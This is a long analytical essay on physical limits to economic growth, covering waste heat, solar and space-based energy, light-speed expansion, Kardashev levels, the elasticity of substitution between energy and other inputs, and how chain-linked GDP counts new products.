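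Much of this sensitivity comes from how the model handles slow innovation. It assumes that output keeps growing at the historical rate even when innovation slows, so extra energy has to make up the shortfall. Energy accounts for only about 2% of the cost of production in the model, which makes it a very poor substitute for innovation. Replacing a 1% loss of productivity takes about 65% more energy. Real firms would be very unlikely to buy that much, and output would grow more slowly instead. The estimates of less than 200 years are therefore a poor guide to when the Earth might overheat. The longer estimates are more informative because they show that modest changes in population and productivity could postpone the limit by a thousand years.

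In the model in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025), production releases heat, and higher temperatures reduce both output and the growth of technology. A separate kind of progress lowers the heat released per unit of output. Curtis and Lugauer set this progress at 0.4% a year, the gap between recent growth in output per person and in energy use. At that rate, output per person in 2300 is 67% below what it would have been without the damage from heat. If the heat per unit of output instead falls by 1% a year, the loss is 19%.

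The losses in these simulations come far too early. Waste heat alone warms the simulated planet by 1 to 2 K by 2100, but energy use growing at 2% a year would reach only about 87 TW by then, enough for 0.05 K of warming. The long-run result is more durable. Growth in the model slows until it matches the rate at which heat per unit of output falls, but it doesn't have to stop. If heat per unit of output falls faster than technology grows, which is 1.9% a year in the model, the damage never appears. Curtis and Lugauer caution that they held saving constant and let technology advance on a fixed path, whereas people facing such losses would probably invest much more in reducing heat.

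### Ways to raise the ceiling

**Solar power.** Sunlight warms the Earth whether or not anyone collects it, so a solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that the planet would otherwise have reflected. Mullan and Haqq-Misra considered perfectly black collectors that turn all the sunlight they receive into useful energy. Since the Earth already absorbs about 70% of sunlight, only about 30% of the energy such collectors supply is additional heat. The power use that would cause 12 K of warming therefore rises from 22,000 to 69,000 TW. At 2% growth, that delays 12 K of warming by about 60 years, to 2430, when collectors would cover 40% of the planet.

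Real panels waste much of the light they absorb. Suppose a panel reflects 5% of the sunlight, converts 20% into electricity, and stands on pale desert that used to reflect 30%. The site now absorbs 95% of the sunlight instead of 70%, so the panel adds 1.25 joules of heat for every joule of electricity. It would add less on darker ground. Even in the desert, it adds less than half as much heat as a coal or nuclear plant. Curtis and Lugauer note that a typical coal plant gives off two joules of heat for each joule of electricity, which also becomes heat when used, and that nuclear plants give off at least as much.

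Solar collectors that reflected as much light as the planet does now would cause no extra warming, so their output would depend only on the area they covered. If they covered the whole Earth, they would supply about 120,000 TW. Energy use growing at 2% a year would reach that level by about 2460.

**Reflecting sunlight.** Engineers could allow for more waste heat by blocking some sunlight, either with fine particles in the upper atmosphere or with mirrors in space. Hein and Rudelle cite an estimate that mirrors with a total mass of about ten million tonnes could block 2% of sunlight. They calculate that this would triple the GDP ceiling in scenario 3. However, their formula includes blocked light that the Earth would have reflected anyway, and excluding it lowers the factor to about 2.4. At 2% growth, the mirrors would delay reaching the ceiling by 44 years using the corrected factor, or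 55 using the original.

Malani and Abbot point out that blocking all sunlight would hardly delay the date at which Earth boils in Murphy's calculation. The delay is about 17 years at 2.3% growth. If the limit were 7 K of warming, the delay would be about 100 years, because sunlight makes up a larger share of the heat a cooler planet radiates. People would also have to grow crops under lamps, which would add to total energy use.

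**Removing greenhouse gases.** In Hein and Rudelle's model, each kelvin of greenhouse warming that people avoid allows about 1,500 TW of waste heat, or 75 times today's energy use. The gain is limited because a black surface at 15 °C emits only 390 watts per square metre, even with nothing above it to trap the radiation. That comes to 199,000 TW for the whole Earth. If people blocked all sunlight and eliminated the greenhouse effect, they could release that much heat, about 10,000 times what they release now, without warming the surface. At 2% growth, energy use would reach that level in 465 years. Going further would require a hotter surface, or radiators hotter or larger than the Earth's surface.

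Moving industry off the planet would reduce waste heat on Earth because the energy would be used in space. Satellites that beam energy to the ground don't help, because people still use that energy and release its heat on Earth. Communications satellites already use power in orbit to serve customers on the ground, though on a tiny scale. Data centres are an obvious candidate for the move because their product is information, which has no mass to ship back.

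Equipment in orbit also has to radiate its heat away. A flat radiator at 27 °C that emits from both sides needs an area of about 1.1 square kilometres to get rid of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) expect clusters of orbiting data centres to need radiators of several square kilometres. They add that rocket launches release heat on Earth, so a data centre has to run in orbit long enough to offset the heat from its launch.

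Hein and Rudelle calculated that once output on Earth reached its ceiling, sustaining total growth of 1% a year would require the space economy to become larger than the Earth's within 70 years. People would need to build a substantial industry in space well before growth on Earth stopped, with investment from an Earth economy still large enough to afford it.

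## Expansion into space and the speed of light

An economy that moved its industry off the Earth would escape the planet's limit on waste heat and have access to far more energy. The Sun emits about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion. The Sun's output is about 30 billion times the 12,000 TW of heat that would warm the planet by 7 K. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would reach 12,000 TW in about 320 years and the Sun's entire output in about 1,540. At 10% a year, it would reach them in about 67 and 320 years. The 30-billionfold increase in available energy would therefore prolong exponential growth by only about 1,220 years at 2% a year, or 250 years at 10%.

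### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses the output of every star in its galaxy. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) adds a fourth level, for a civilisation that uses the output of every galaxy it could ever reach.

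| Energy supply | Power (watts) | Headroom over today's use | Wait at 2% growth | Wait at 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth (Type I) | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 8,700 | 460 years | 95 years |
| The Sun (Type II) | 3.8×10²⁶ | 1.9×10¹³ | 1,540 years | 320 years |
| The Milky Way (Type III) | 4×10³⁷ | 2×10²⁴ | 2,830 years | 590 years |
| All reachable galaxies | 4×10⁴⁶ | 2×10³³ | 3,870 years | 800 years |

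The waits in the last two rows are impossibly short, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. Mullan and Haqq-Misra's projection has the same problem. If energy use grows by 2.6% a year, it matches the Sun's whole output around 3140 and the galaxy's around 4030, which gives people fewer than 900 years to get from one star to all the others.

Using the Sun's whole output is compatible with known physics. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how a civilisation could surround its star with collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so the usual design is a swarm of separate collectors, each in its own orbit. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that the planet Mercury contains enough material. Half its mass, spread over a sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, equivalent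 to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. A reflecting film could be much thinner. The paper estimates that automated machines could finish the work in about 31 years.

A swarm also has to shed heat, but it has far more surface area than a planet. If the collectors formed a complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun and radiated only outwards, their temperature would settle at about 120 °C, or about 5 °C at twice that distance.

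### From exponential to polynomial growth

Once people use all the Sun's output, they need other stars. Suppose that a civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light, c. After t years it occupies a sphere of radius ct, whose volume is

V = (4/3)π(ct)³.

If stars are equally common everywhere, the resources inside the sphere are proportional to t³. Write them as R = at³, where a is a constant. Each year they increase by 3at², so their growth rate is

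**3at² / at³ = 3/t.**

The constant cancels, so a region with more stars would provide more resources but no faster growth. Speed does not affect the growth rate either. Ships that flew at half the speed of light would reach an eighth as many stars in a given time, but the number of stars reached would still grow at the rate 3/t.

The growth rate of resources falls to 10% a year after 30 years of expansion, 2% after 150 years and 0.1% after 3,000. Resources grow with the cube of time, and 1.26 cubed is about 2, so each doubling takes 26% as long as the expansion has already lasted. After 150 years the next doubling takes 39 years, and after 1,000 years it takes 260. This growth is polynomial rather than exponential, so it never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling. If the value people obtained from each unit of resources also rose by 1% a year, output would grow by more than 2% a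 year for the first 300 years instead of 150.

The smooth formula describes the first few decades poorly because few stars are close to the Sun. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) counts 52 stars within 15 light-years. The density it gives for the Sun's neighbourhood implies about 450 stars within 30 light-years and 57,000 within 150.

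The shape of the galaxy slows growth further. Its disc is about 1,000 light-years thick, so an expansion at the speed of light that started midway between the top and bottom would reach both after about 500 years. After that, it would gain stars mainly along the disc, and the total number of stars reached would grow with t² instead of t³. The growth rate would then be 2/t instead of 3/t, which at 500 years is 0.4% a year instead of 0.6%.

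A civilisation would not have to expand at full speed from the start. To keep resources growing at a constant rate r, it has to extend its radius by r/3 each year. At 2% growth, a frontier 15 light-years away must advance at a tenth of the speed of light. The required speed rises with the radius and reaches the speed of light at

**radius = 3c/r,**

which is 150 light-years at 2% growth and 30 at 10%.

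McInnes (2002) called this sphere the "light cage". He calculated that a civilisation starting from a sphere the size of the Earth and growing by 1% a year would hit the cage after about 8,000 years, at a radius of 300 light-years. That date is much too late, because the calculation assumes constant population density, with as many people per cubic kilometre in interstellar space as on Earth. Von Hoerner (1975) estimated that a population growing by 2% a year would reach the limit around 2500, at a radius of about 160 light-years. Mullan and Haqq-Misra revisited his estimate using recent population growth rates of 0.87% to 1.23%, and found that the limit would be reached between 2900 and 3400, at a radius of 230 to 330 light-years. By then people might occupy about 100,000 worlds.

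If ships can reach only a fraction β of the speed of light, the radius is multiplied by β and the limit arrives (3/r) × ln(1/β) years sooner. At a tenth of the speed of light and 2% growth, that is about 345 years sooner. At the same speed and 10% growth, the radius would be only 3 light-years, and no star except the Sun is that close. An economy growing that fast would need faster ships before other stars could help sustain its growth.

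According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), McInnes thought that a civilisation reaching the cage would either collapse or deliberately limit its growth. The geometry also allows a civilisation to stop growing in its older regions while it keeps expanding at the frontier. McInnes considered this case and found that such a civilisation could fill the galaxy in a few million years.

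People near the Sun might gain very little from this expansion. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* argues that shipping resources between stars makes little sense, because the people who need them weigh much less and can move instead. The rate 3/t would then describe the combined growth of many nearly separate economies. The energy supply of people around the Sun would stop growing once they had finished their swarm.

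### Five limits in one formula

Nachtrieb and Smith bring the limits on Earth and in space together in one formula:

**t = k/r.**

Here r is the growth rate of energy use, t is the time until growth reaches a limit, and k is a coefficient for that limit. For a limit on power, k is the natural logarithm of the headroom, so the formula is the same as the earlier one for headroom except that r replaces ln(1+g). This makes t about 1% shorter at 2% growth and 7% shorter at 15%.

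Two of the coefficients change with the growth rate. Fuel gets used up, so its limit depends on total past use as well as the current rate. The coefficient for the light-speed limit falls as growth gets faster, because the frontier reaches the speed of light at a smaller radius, with fewer stars inside.

| Limit | Coefficient k | Wait at 1% | Wait at 2% | Wait at 10% | Wait at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
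| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 years | 455 years | 91 years | 61 years |
| Waste heat brings the Earth to boiling point | 10.0 | 1,000 years | 500 years | 100 years | 67 years |
| All fuel on Earth, including deuterium | 19.3 to 22.0 | 1,930 years | 1,000 years | 216 years | 147 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 3,060 years | 1,530 years | 306 years | 204 years |
| Frontier moving at the speed of light | 43.6 to 35.5 | 4,360 years | 2,080 years | 367 years | 237 years |

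Growth of 2% a year from 2026 would reach the light-speed limit around the year 4100, while growth of 15% a year would reach it around 2260. Travel between stars adds about 550 years of growth at 2% a year, but only about 60 years at 10%.

The coefficient for boiling is slightly too high. A value of 10.0 implies that the Earth starts at 255 K, the temperature it would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 288 K gives 9.3, which means boiling would come about 35 years sooner at 2% growth.

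Nachtrieb and Smith round the light-speed coefficient up to 50 and describe the limit as a galactic, Type III civilisation. At 15% growth, that rounding increases the time to reach the limit from 237 years to 333. It also makes the civilisation seem larger than it would be. At that growth rate, the frontier would reach the speed of light only 20 light-years from the Sun, with about 130 stars inside it. Even at 1% growth, the sphere would contain about 450,000 stars, a tiny fraction of the galaxy.

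The 15% growth rate is a more serious problem. It is the recent growth rate of electricity use in data centres, whereas world energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, so their growth adds about 0.2 percentage points to the growth of total electricity use. Nachtrieb and Smith expect data centres to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but growth rates of 15% for data centres and 2% for everything else put that date closer to 2056.

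The short waits in the last column come from applying 15% growth to all energy use from the first year. If data centres instead started with 1.5% of all energy use, which is more than their current share, and grew by 15% a year, their heat would take about 95 years to bring the Earth to boiling point, not 67. That is still very soon, but data centres have sustained this growth rate for about five years and would have to keep it up for most of a century. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

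They also ran a simulation with separate growth rates for AI and for other uses. In it, solar panels cover the Earth's land and sea by about 2100, and the oceans run out of deuterium in about 2200. The simulation leaves out the climate, so waste heat does not stop growth first.

Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's energy use keeps growing. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit if this happened. That interest doesn't affect the formula and coefficients, which are easy to check, but it is a reason to be more suspicious of the choice of 15% as the headline growth rate.

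### Whether civilisations must climb the scale

The Kardashev scale gives the energy available to a civilisation at each level. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Jacob Haqq-Misra, Clément Vidal and George Profitiliotis interpret the scale as a "luminosity limit", the most energy a civilisation could get from starlight within a region of a given size. They question the idea that the scale is a path civilisations follow, which is how people often treat it. A civilisation can settle a large region and use far less energy than its stars provide.

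They compared this limit with ten scenarios for the Earth's technology a thousand years from now. Haqq-Misra and other colleagues had created the scenarios by combining political, economic, social and technological assumptions and discarding the inconsistent combinations. All ten fall below the luminosity limit, and only one uses more energy than a Type I civilisation. In a scenario called "Golden Age", people operate from Venus to Neptune but use only a third more energy than the world does today. Two scenarios use less energy than today.

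Even in the highest-energy scenario, energy use grows by an average of just under 1% a year for a thousand years, reaching about 17,000 times today's level. In the other nine scenarios, it grows by less than 0.4% a year on average, or shrinks.

These scenarios are not forecasts, and nobody has assigned them probabilities. All of them assume that humans remain a single species and that the Earth's biosphere survives, and Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis acknowledge that their method may be biased towards such futures. The scenarios do show that the idea of a long-lived, spacefaring civilisation with modest energy use is not self-contradictory. Armstrong and Sandberg give a reason to doubt that everyone would settle for this. A civilisation stays small only if all its members refrain from expanding, or if those who refrain can stop the others. A single group that had enough energy and wanted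 to spread could start an expansion on its own. Their argument is a reason to think expansion into space more likely, but it doesn't imply that energy use would grow at a steady percentage rate.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* also points out that starlight is not the absolute limit on energy. A star turns only a small part of its mass into light during its lifetime, and a civilisation might find a way to release more. The study discusses hypothetical "stellivores", civilisations that feed on the matter of stars. Even for them, E = mc² limits the energy available from a given mass. Converting the whole Sun into energy would yield about 1.8×10⁴⁷ joules. If energy use grew by 2% a year, people would use it up in about 2,900 years, less than twice the time needed to reach the limit on sunlight. Ord notes that matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light. At that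 efficiency, the Sun's energy would run out about 145 years sooner.

### The reachable universe

In a universe that stayed the same size, a civilisation could go on reaching new galaxies for ever, though its growth rate would keep falling. Our universe is expanding, and according to the standard cosmological model the expansion is accelerating. Galaxies beyond a certain distance are therefore permanently out of reach, even for light.

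Ord calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. This region, which he calls the "affectable universe", contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those observable in principle. About three more galaxies move out of reach every year, but that is only about one five-billionth of the region's volume. Waiting a million years before setting out would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. In about 150 billion years, even light will be unable to leave the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together around our own.

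The volume that ships can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed, so ships with a top speed of a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of this matter. Even at the speed of light, settling half the reachable galaxies would take 30 billion years. If people then used all the starlight in those galaxies, energy use would have grown 10³³-fold, an average of only about 0.00000025% a year.

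An economy of that size would not stay connected. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) finds that if a civilisation expands faster than about 26% of the speed of light, most of the volume it finally occupies can never send a signal to its home galaxy. The share that can is 1/(1+f)³, where f is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, so it falls towards an eighth as f approaches 1. GDP normally describes economies whose members can trade, so it is unclear what the combined output of regions that can never exchange messages would mean.

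These figures depend on the standard model's assumption that dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, has a constant density. Observations are consistent with this assumption but do not yet exclude the alternatives. If the acceleration eventually stopped, the number of reachable galaxies might be unlimited. Ord suspects that usable resources would still be finite, because most matter may decay before anyone reaches it and other civilisations might claim the rest. Exponential growth would still not return, because ships still could not travel faster than light. If dark energy instead grew denser over time, the expansion could tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms.

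The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman had earlier argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilisation must eventually end in a universe with constant dark energy. They conceded that such remote limits may be of more philosophical than practical interest.

Reaching other galaxies may take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a swarm of solar collectors powering fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, that fire probes directly at every reachable galaxy. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Faster probes reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries those galaxies out of reach, but they need better rockets to stop.

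| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Mass of each probe | Galaxies within reach | Swarm output needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of light speed | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% of light speed | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Even the last row has far fewer galaxies than Ord's 20 billion, because the coasting probes lose speed as space expands and Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

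Nobody knows how to make a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and build an industry there. Armstrong and Sandberg point to acorns, which weigh about a gram and grow into large structures that make more acorns, but an acorn needs soil, water and air. If the machine weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would use between 938 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If large dust particles were ten times as common between galaxies as they assumed, getting beyond the Local Group would be difficult. A fission rocket would weigh 31 tonnes if it had to stop from 50% of the speed of light, but 32 million tonnes if it had to stop from 80%.

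Even if all of this worked, the distances would keep growth slow. The Virgo cluster, the nearest cluster of galaxies, is about 50 million light-years away and contains around 1,000 galaxies. A civilisation that already used the whole Milky Way could increase its resources roughly a thousandfold by settling the cluster. But the fastest possible journey would take 50 million years, so its resources would grow by an average of 0.000014% a year.

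## Growth on a fixed supply of energy

Whether people stay on Earth or spread among the stars, their energy supply will eventually grow so slowly that it is almost constant. From then on, GDP can grow much only if people get more value from each joule, either by using energy more efficiently or by spending more on things that need little energy, such as counselling or trade in old paintings.

### The argument from cheap energy

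Murphy argues that neither of these can sustain growth for long. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Gains in energy efficiency are bounded.
2. Once those gains run out, GDP can grow only if physical goods, including energy, take a share of spending that falls towards zero.
3. Physical goods are essential and their supply is limited, so they cannot become arbitrarily cheap.

Therefore their share stops falling at some point, and growth stops too.

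The evidence for the first premise comes from ordinary machines. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of the electricity they use into motion. If a motor at 90% improved by 1% a year, roughly the historical pace for appliances and vehicles, it would reach 100% in 11 years. LED lamps give ten times as much light per joule as incandescent bulbs, and the theoretical limit for white light is only about three times higher than that. At 1% a year, lamps would reach it in 110 years. Murphy adds in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a reconstruction of his dinner conversation with an economics professor, that heating a litre of water by 1 °C will always take 4,184 joules. The water does need that much heat, but a heat pump can draw most of it from the outside air and use far less electricity.

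These limits apply to devices, but people care about what the devices do for them. A motor can't exceed 100% efficiency, but a lighter car takes less energy to move, and a video call can replace a flight. The economist at the dinner made this point, and Murphy accepted that such changes would continue but replied that everything of economic value requires some energy.

For the second premise, Murphy supposes that half of all spending goes on physical goods when their supply stops growing, and that GDP keeps growing by 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century. Physical goods would then account for 5% of spending after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. *Economic Growth Limits*, a web version of a chapter from his textbook, presents the same calculation in hours of work. If it initially takes 1,000 hours of work a year to pay for food, heating, transport and manufactured goods, it would take six minutes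 a year four centuries later.

Murphy considers this absurd. If essential goods became that cheap, he argues, one person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. The economist eventually agreed that energy's share of GDP, which they took to be 5–10% today, would never fall below about 1%. The textbook chapter suggests a minimum of about 10% for all the physical essentials together. If their share fell from 50% to 10%, the economy could grow fivefold, which takes 70 years at 2.3% a year.

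### Whether essential goods must be expensive

Economists reply that farming has already gone through such a decline. It once employed most workers in what are now rich countries, and today it produces only a percent or two of their GDP, though food is as essential as before.

The comparison is imperfect because Murphy's third premise is about a supply that cannot grow, and the supply of food was never fixed. Harvests grew enormously while farming's share fell, partly because farmers used more energy as fertiliser and diesel. But farming does show that an essential good need not be expensive. People can eat only so much, so as they grew richer they spent most of the extra money on other things. Similarly, anyone who controlled all the world's drinking water could charge a fortune for it, but water is cheap because its price reflects what people will pay for one more litre, and most people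 already have enough. Energy could become cheap in the same way if people wanted little more of it as they grew richer.

The second premise has a more serious problem. GDP can keep growing even if energy's share of spending never falls. Suppose people spend $10 on energy and $90 on everything else. A year later, they use the same amount of energy to produce 2% more of everything else, which is worth $91.80 at unchanged prices. For energy to keep its 10% share, its price must rise by 2%, so that people spend $10.20 on it. Total spending has risen by $2, of which $0.20 is due to the higher price. The other $1.80 is real growth of 1.8%.

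At the dinner, Murphy argued that once energy's share reached its minimum, any further rise in GDP would be inflation. In this example, inflation accounts for only a tenth of the rise. Growth could continue at 1.8% forever, with energy always taking a tenth of spending, if people could keep producing 2% more of everything else each year from the same energy. If they could not, they would bid against one another for energy and its share of spending would rise. A fixed supply of energy would therefore stop growth by becoming too expensive, and whether this happens depends on how easily other things can replace energy.

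### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace energy with other inputs. If energy becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, and firms use about 5% less of it relative to those inputs, σ is 0.5. At σ = 0, firms need energy in a fixed proportion to other inputs and can't replace any of it.

A standard production function shows how σ determines the limit. Let E be energy and A be everything else that goes into production, including machines, labour and the knowledge that makes them productive. Measure E, A and output Y relative to their levels when energy use stops growing, so that all three start at 1. Let a be energy's initial share of the value of output. If σ is constant and not equal to 1,

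**Y = [a × E^ρ + (1−a) × A^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.**

Since energy use is constant, E stays at 1 and the first term is simply a. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. However large A becomes, output can never exceed

**a^(1/ρ) = a^(σ/(σ−1)).**

With a = 0.1, the ceiling is 10 times the starting level of output at σ = 0.5, and 10,000 times at σ = 0.8. If energy starts with a smaller share, the ceiling is higher. With a = 0.05, it is 20 times at σ = 0.5 and 160,000 times at σ = 0.8.

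At σ = 1 the function becomes Y = E^a × A^(1−a). If a = 0.1, energy always takes 10% of spending. With E constant, output is then proportional to A^0.9, which has no ceiling. Output would be zero without energy, so a good can be essential and fixed in supply without stopping growth. Output has no ceiling when σ is above 1 either, but the formula then gives positive output with no energy. That is physically impossible, so σ cannot be above 1 under all conditions.

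The table shows how output grows if A grows by 2% a year and energy starts with a 10% share. If energy use could also grow by 2% a year, output would be 7.2 times its initial level after 100 years and 52 times after 200.

| σ | Ceiling on output | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 5.7 | 28 | 1,050 |
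| 1 | None | 5.9 | 35 | 7,400 |

For the first century, output at σ = 0.8 is hard to tell apart from output at σ = 1, though only the economy with σ = 0.8 has a ceiling. Energy's share of spending is an earlier sign of that ceiling. If firms pay for energy according to what it adds to output, its share is a × Y^((1−σ)/σ), and output grows at the growth rate of A multiplied by the share that does not go to energy. At σ = 0.5, energy's share rises from 10% to 45% after a century and 85% after two, as growth slows from 1.8% to 0.3% a year over the two centuries.

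If technology lets each joule do the work of m joules today, the ceiling on output rises by a factor of m. With σ = 0.5 and a fivefold improvement, output could grow 50-fold instead of tenfold. Limits on energy efficiency matter only if σ is below 1, and even then the value of σ may matter far more. For example, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the ceiling a thousandfold.

### Estimates of σ

Most estimates of σ are well below 1. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (Inoue, Taniguchi and Yamada, 2020) used data on industries in 12 rich countries from 1978 to 2005. Its estimates for energy and other inputs ranged from 0.30 to 0.45, and the researchers preferred 0.42. Firms may use less energy per worker in response to its price or because they have adopted a new technology, but σ measures only the response to price. To separate the two, Inoue and colleagues allowed each country and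 sector its own trend in technology. They also predicted changes in a country's goods industries from changes in its service industries, and the reverse, so that a new technology in one sector would not distort the estimate for that sector.

At σ = 0.42 and a 10% share for energy, output could grow only 5.3-fold without better energy-saving technology. The margin of error in the estimate allows anything from less than a twofold increase to about a 50-fold one.

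Other methods also give values of σ below 1. *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth* (Stern and Kander, 2010) found this in 200 years of Swedish data. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) studied fossil energy in the United States since 1949. Whenever the price of fossil energy jumped, its share of output rose almost in proportion, because firms could not quickly use less. The paper concluded that σ is close to zero from one year to the next, and used 0.02 in its illustration.

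The figure of 0.02 is unsuitable for the formula for the ceiling because it leaves out slower adjustment. It would imply that output on a fixed supply of energy could never rise by more than 5%. A factory can't replace its furnaces within a year of an oil shock, but its owners can redesign everything in it over 50 years. Hassler and colleagues treat this slower adjustment as energy-saving technology. On their measure, that technology improved by 0.1% a year before the first oil shock in 1973 and by 2.54% a year afterwards, so firms and inventors evidently responded to the higher price.

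Even a good long-run estimate of σ would be a weak guide to the ceiling. Fossil energy's share of US output stayed between roughly 1% and 5% over the period that Hassler and colleagues studied, whereas energy's share at the ceiling is 100%. No economist has observed an industrial economy near that point, and the formula assumes that σ stays constant all the way there. σ could rise as people switch to services that need little energy, or fall as they exhaust the easy ways of saving energy. Economists in the tradition of Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who based limits to growth on entropy, would expect it to fall.

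### How far GDP has separated from energy use

Economists call it decoupling when GDP grows faster than energy or material use. The decoupling is absolute if that use stays constant or falls while GDP grows.

The world economy has not achieved absolute decoupling from energy. According to Murphy, energy use per dollar of real GDP has fallen by about 1.1% a year since the 1960s. Total energy use still grew by about 2% a year, because GDP grew faster than energy use per dollar fell. If total energy use stopped growing and energy use per dollar kept falling at the same pace, GDP would grow by about 1.1% a year and double every 63 years.

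Some rich countries have done better. Britain uses less energy than it did in the early 2000s, although its real GDP has risen. National figures can exaggerate this kind of progress, because a country that closes a steelworks and imports the steel has only moved the energy use abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Murphy cites research which found that much of Switzerland's decoupling was of this sort.

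Comparing rich and poor countries gives little reason to expect energy use to fall as countries develop. *Economic Growth Limits* notes that GDP per person in the United States is about 30 times as high as in India, while energy use per dollar is about half as high. An average American therefore uses about 15 times as much energy as an average Indian. The chapter finds no evidence that a prosperous country can operate on even a quarter of the 4 megajoules per dollar typical of developed countries.

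All these figures come from a time when energy supplies were growing. Under a fixed supply, energy would become more expensive, and the experience of the 1970s suggests that people would try harder to save it. Hassler and colleagues built a model in which researchers can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labour more productive, and shift towards whichever is more profitable. As fossil fuels run down in the model, the share of output spent on them settles at about 7% and consumption continues to grow by about 1.9% a year. Without research into saving energy, that share could rise to 100%.

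This optimistic result assumes that efficiency can improve for ever. In the model, fossil fuel use eventually falls towards zero while output keeps growing, so output per joule has to rise without limit. Murphy's first premise rules this out for motors and lamps. It could happen in the economy as a whole only if people kept creating products whose value depended less and less on energy.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) model growth in which every technology eventually runs out of possible improvements. Firms close when they exhaust their ideas, and new firms with technologies that can still improve replace them, so growth continues at a constant rate. The progression from candles to gas lamps, light bulbs and LEDs fits this pattern. But the model assumes that researchers will always find another technology with room for improvement, and in lighting, physical limits allow only about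 a threefold further gain.

### How real GDP counts new products

A permanent supply of new products would also affect how statisticians measure growth. To measure it over a long period, they use a method called chain-linking, in which they compare each year with the one before and multiply the annual growth factors together.

Each year's real GDP growth is the average growth rate of all products, weighted by their shares of spending. If people spend 80% of their money on food and 20% on computers, and production rises by 1% for food and 30% for computers, real GDP grows by 0.8 + 6 = 6.8%. The next year's calculation uses the new shares. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to apply one base year's prices to many years. In a passage quoted in a discussion of *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, it explained that this made growth rates "highly sensitive to the arbitrary choice of the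 base year". The rapid fall in computer prices had made the problem urgent.

A new product has no price in the year before it appears. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) describes two ways to measure growth despite this. Statisticians can value both years' output at the later year's prices, or they can take the change in total spending and adjust it for price changes using only products on sale in both years. Neither method captures what people would have paid for the first doses of penicillin in the year before anyone could buy them. Once a product is on the market, its growth counts in proportion to its share of spending.

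Chain-linked GDP can therefore grow without any increase in the amount people produce. In one of Horii's examples, a company introduces one new drug each period. Each drug costs $2 when it is new and $1 afterwards. People buy one dose in each of the drug's first two periods and none after that, because the disease is gone.

| | Doses last period | Doses this period | Price this period |
|---|---|---|---|
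| Drug introduced two periods ago | 1 | 0 | $1 |
| Drug introduced last period | 1 | 1 | $1 |
| New drug | 0 | 1 | $2 |
| Total value at this period's prices | $2 | $3 | |

Real GDP grows by 50% in every period. After 20 periods, chain-linked GDP is more than 3,000 times higher, although the economy still makes two doses per period.

Horii shows that the same effect can arise in a full model of an economy with a constant population. The effect requires a steady flow of new products, prices that fall as each product ages relative to newer ones, and limited spending on very old products. The number of products need only grow by a constant amount each year. In one numerical case, producers of a new product raise their productivity by 4% a year at first, then ever more slowly. Measured GDP grows by 2% a year forever, although neither the quality nor the quantity of any product grows at a constant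 percentage rate.

### Measured growth without rising wellbeing

Growth of this kind may or may not make people better off. If each new drug cures a disease that nobody could treat before, people's lives improve. Horii also considers products that people value only for their novelty, such as fashionable clothes. If old clothes lose their appeal as fast as new ones appear, wellbeing stays constant while measured GDP grows. If clothes also leave the shops after a fixed number of years, the economy produces the same quantities every year. Measured GDP can therefore grow forever while physical production and wellbeing stay within fixed bounds.

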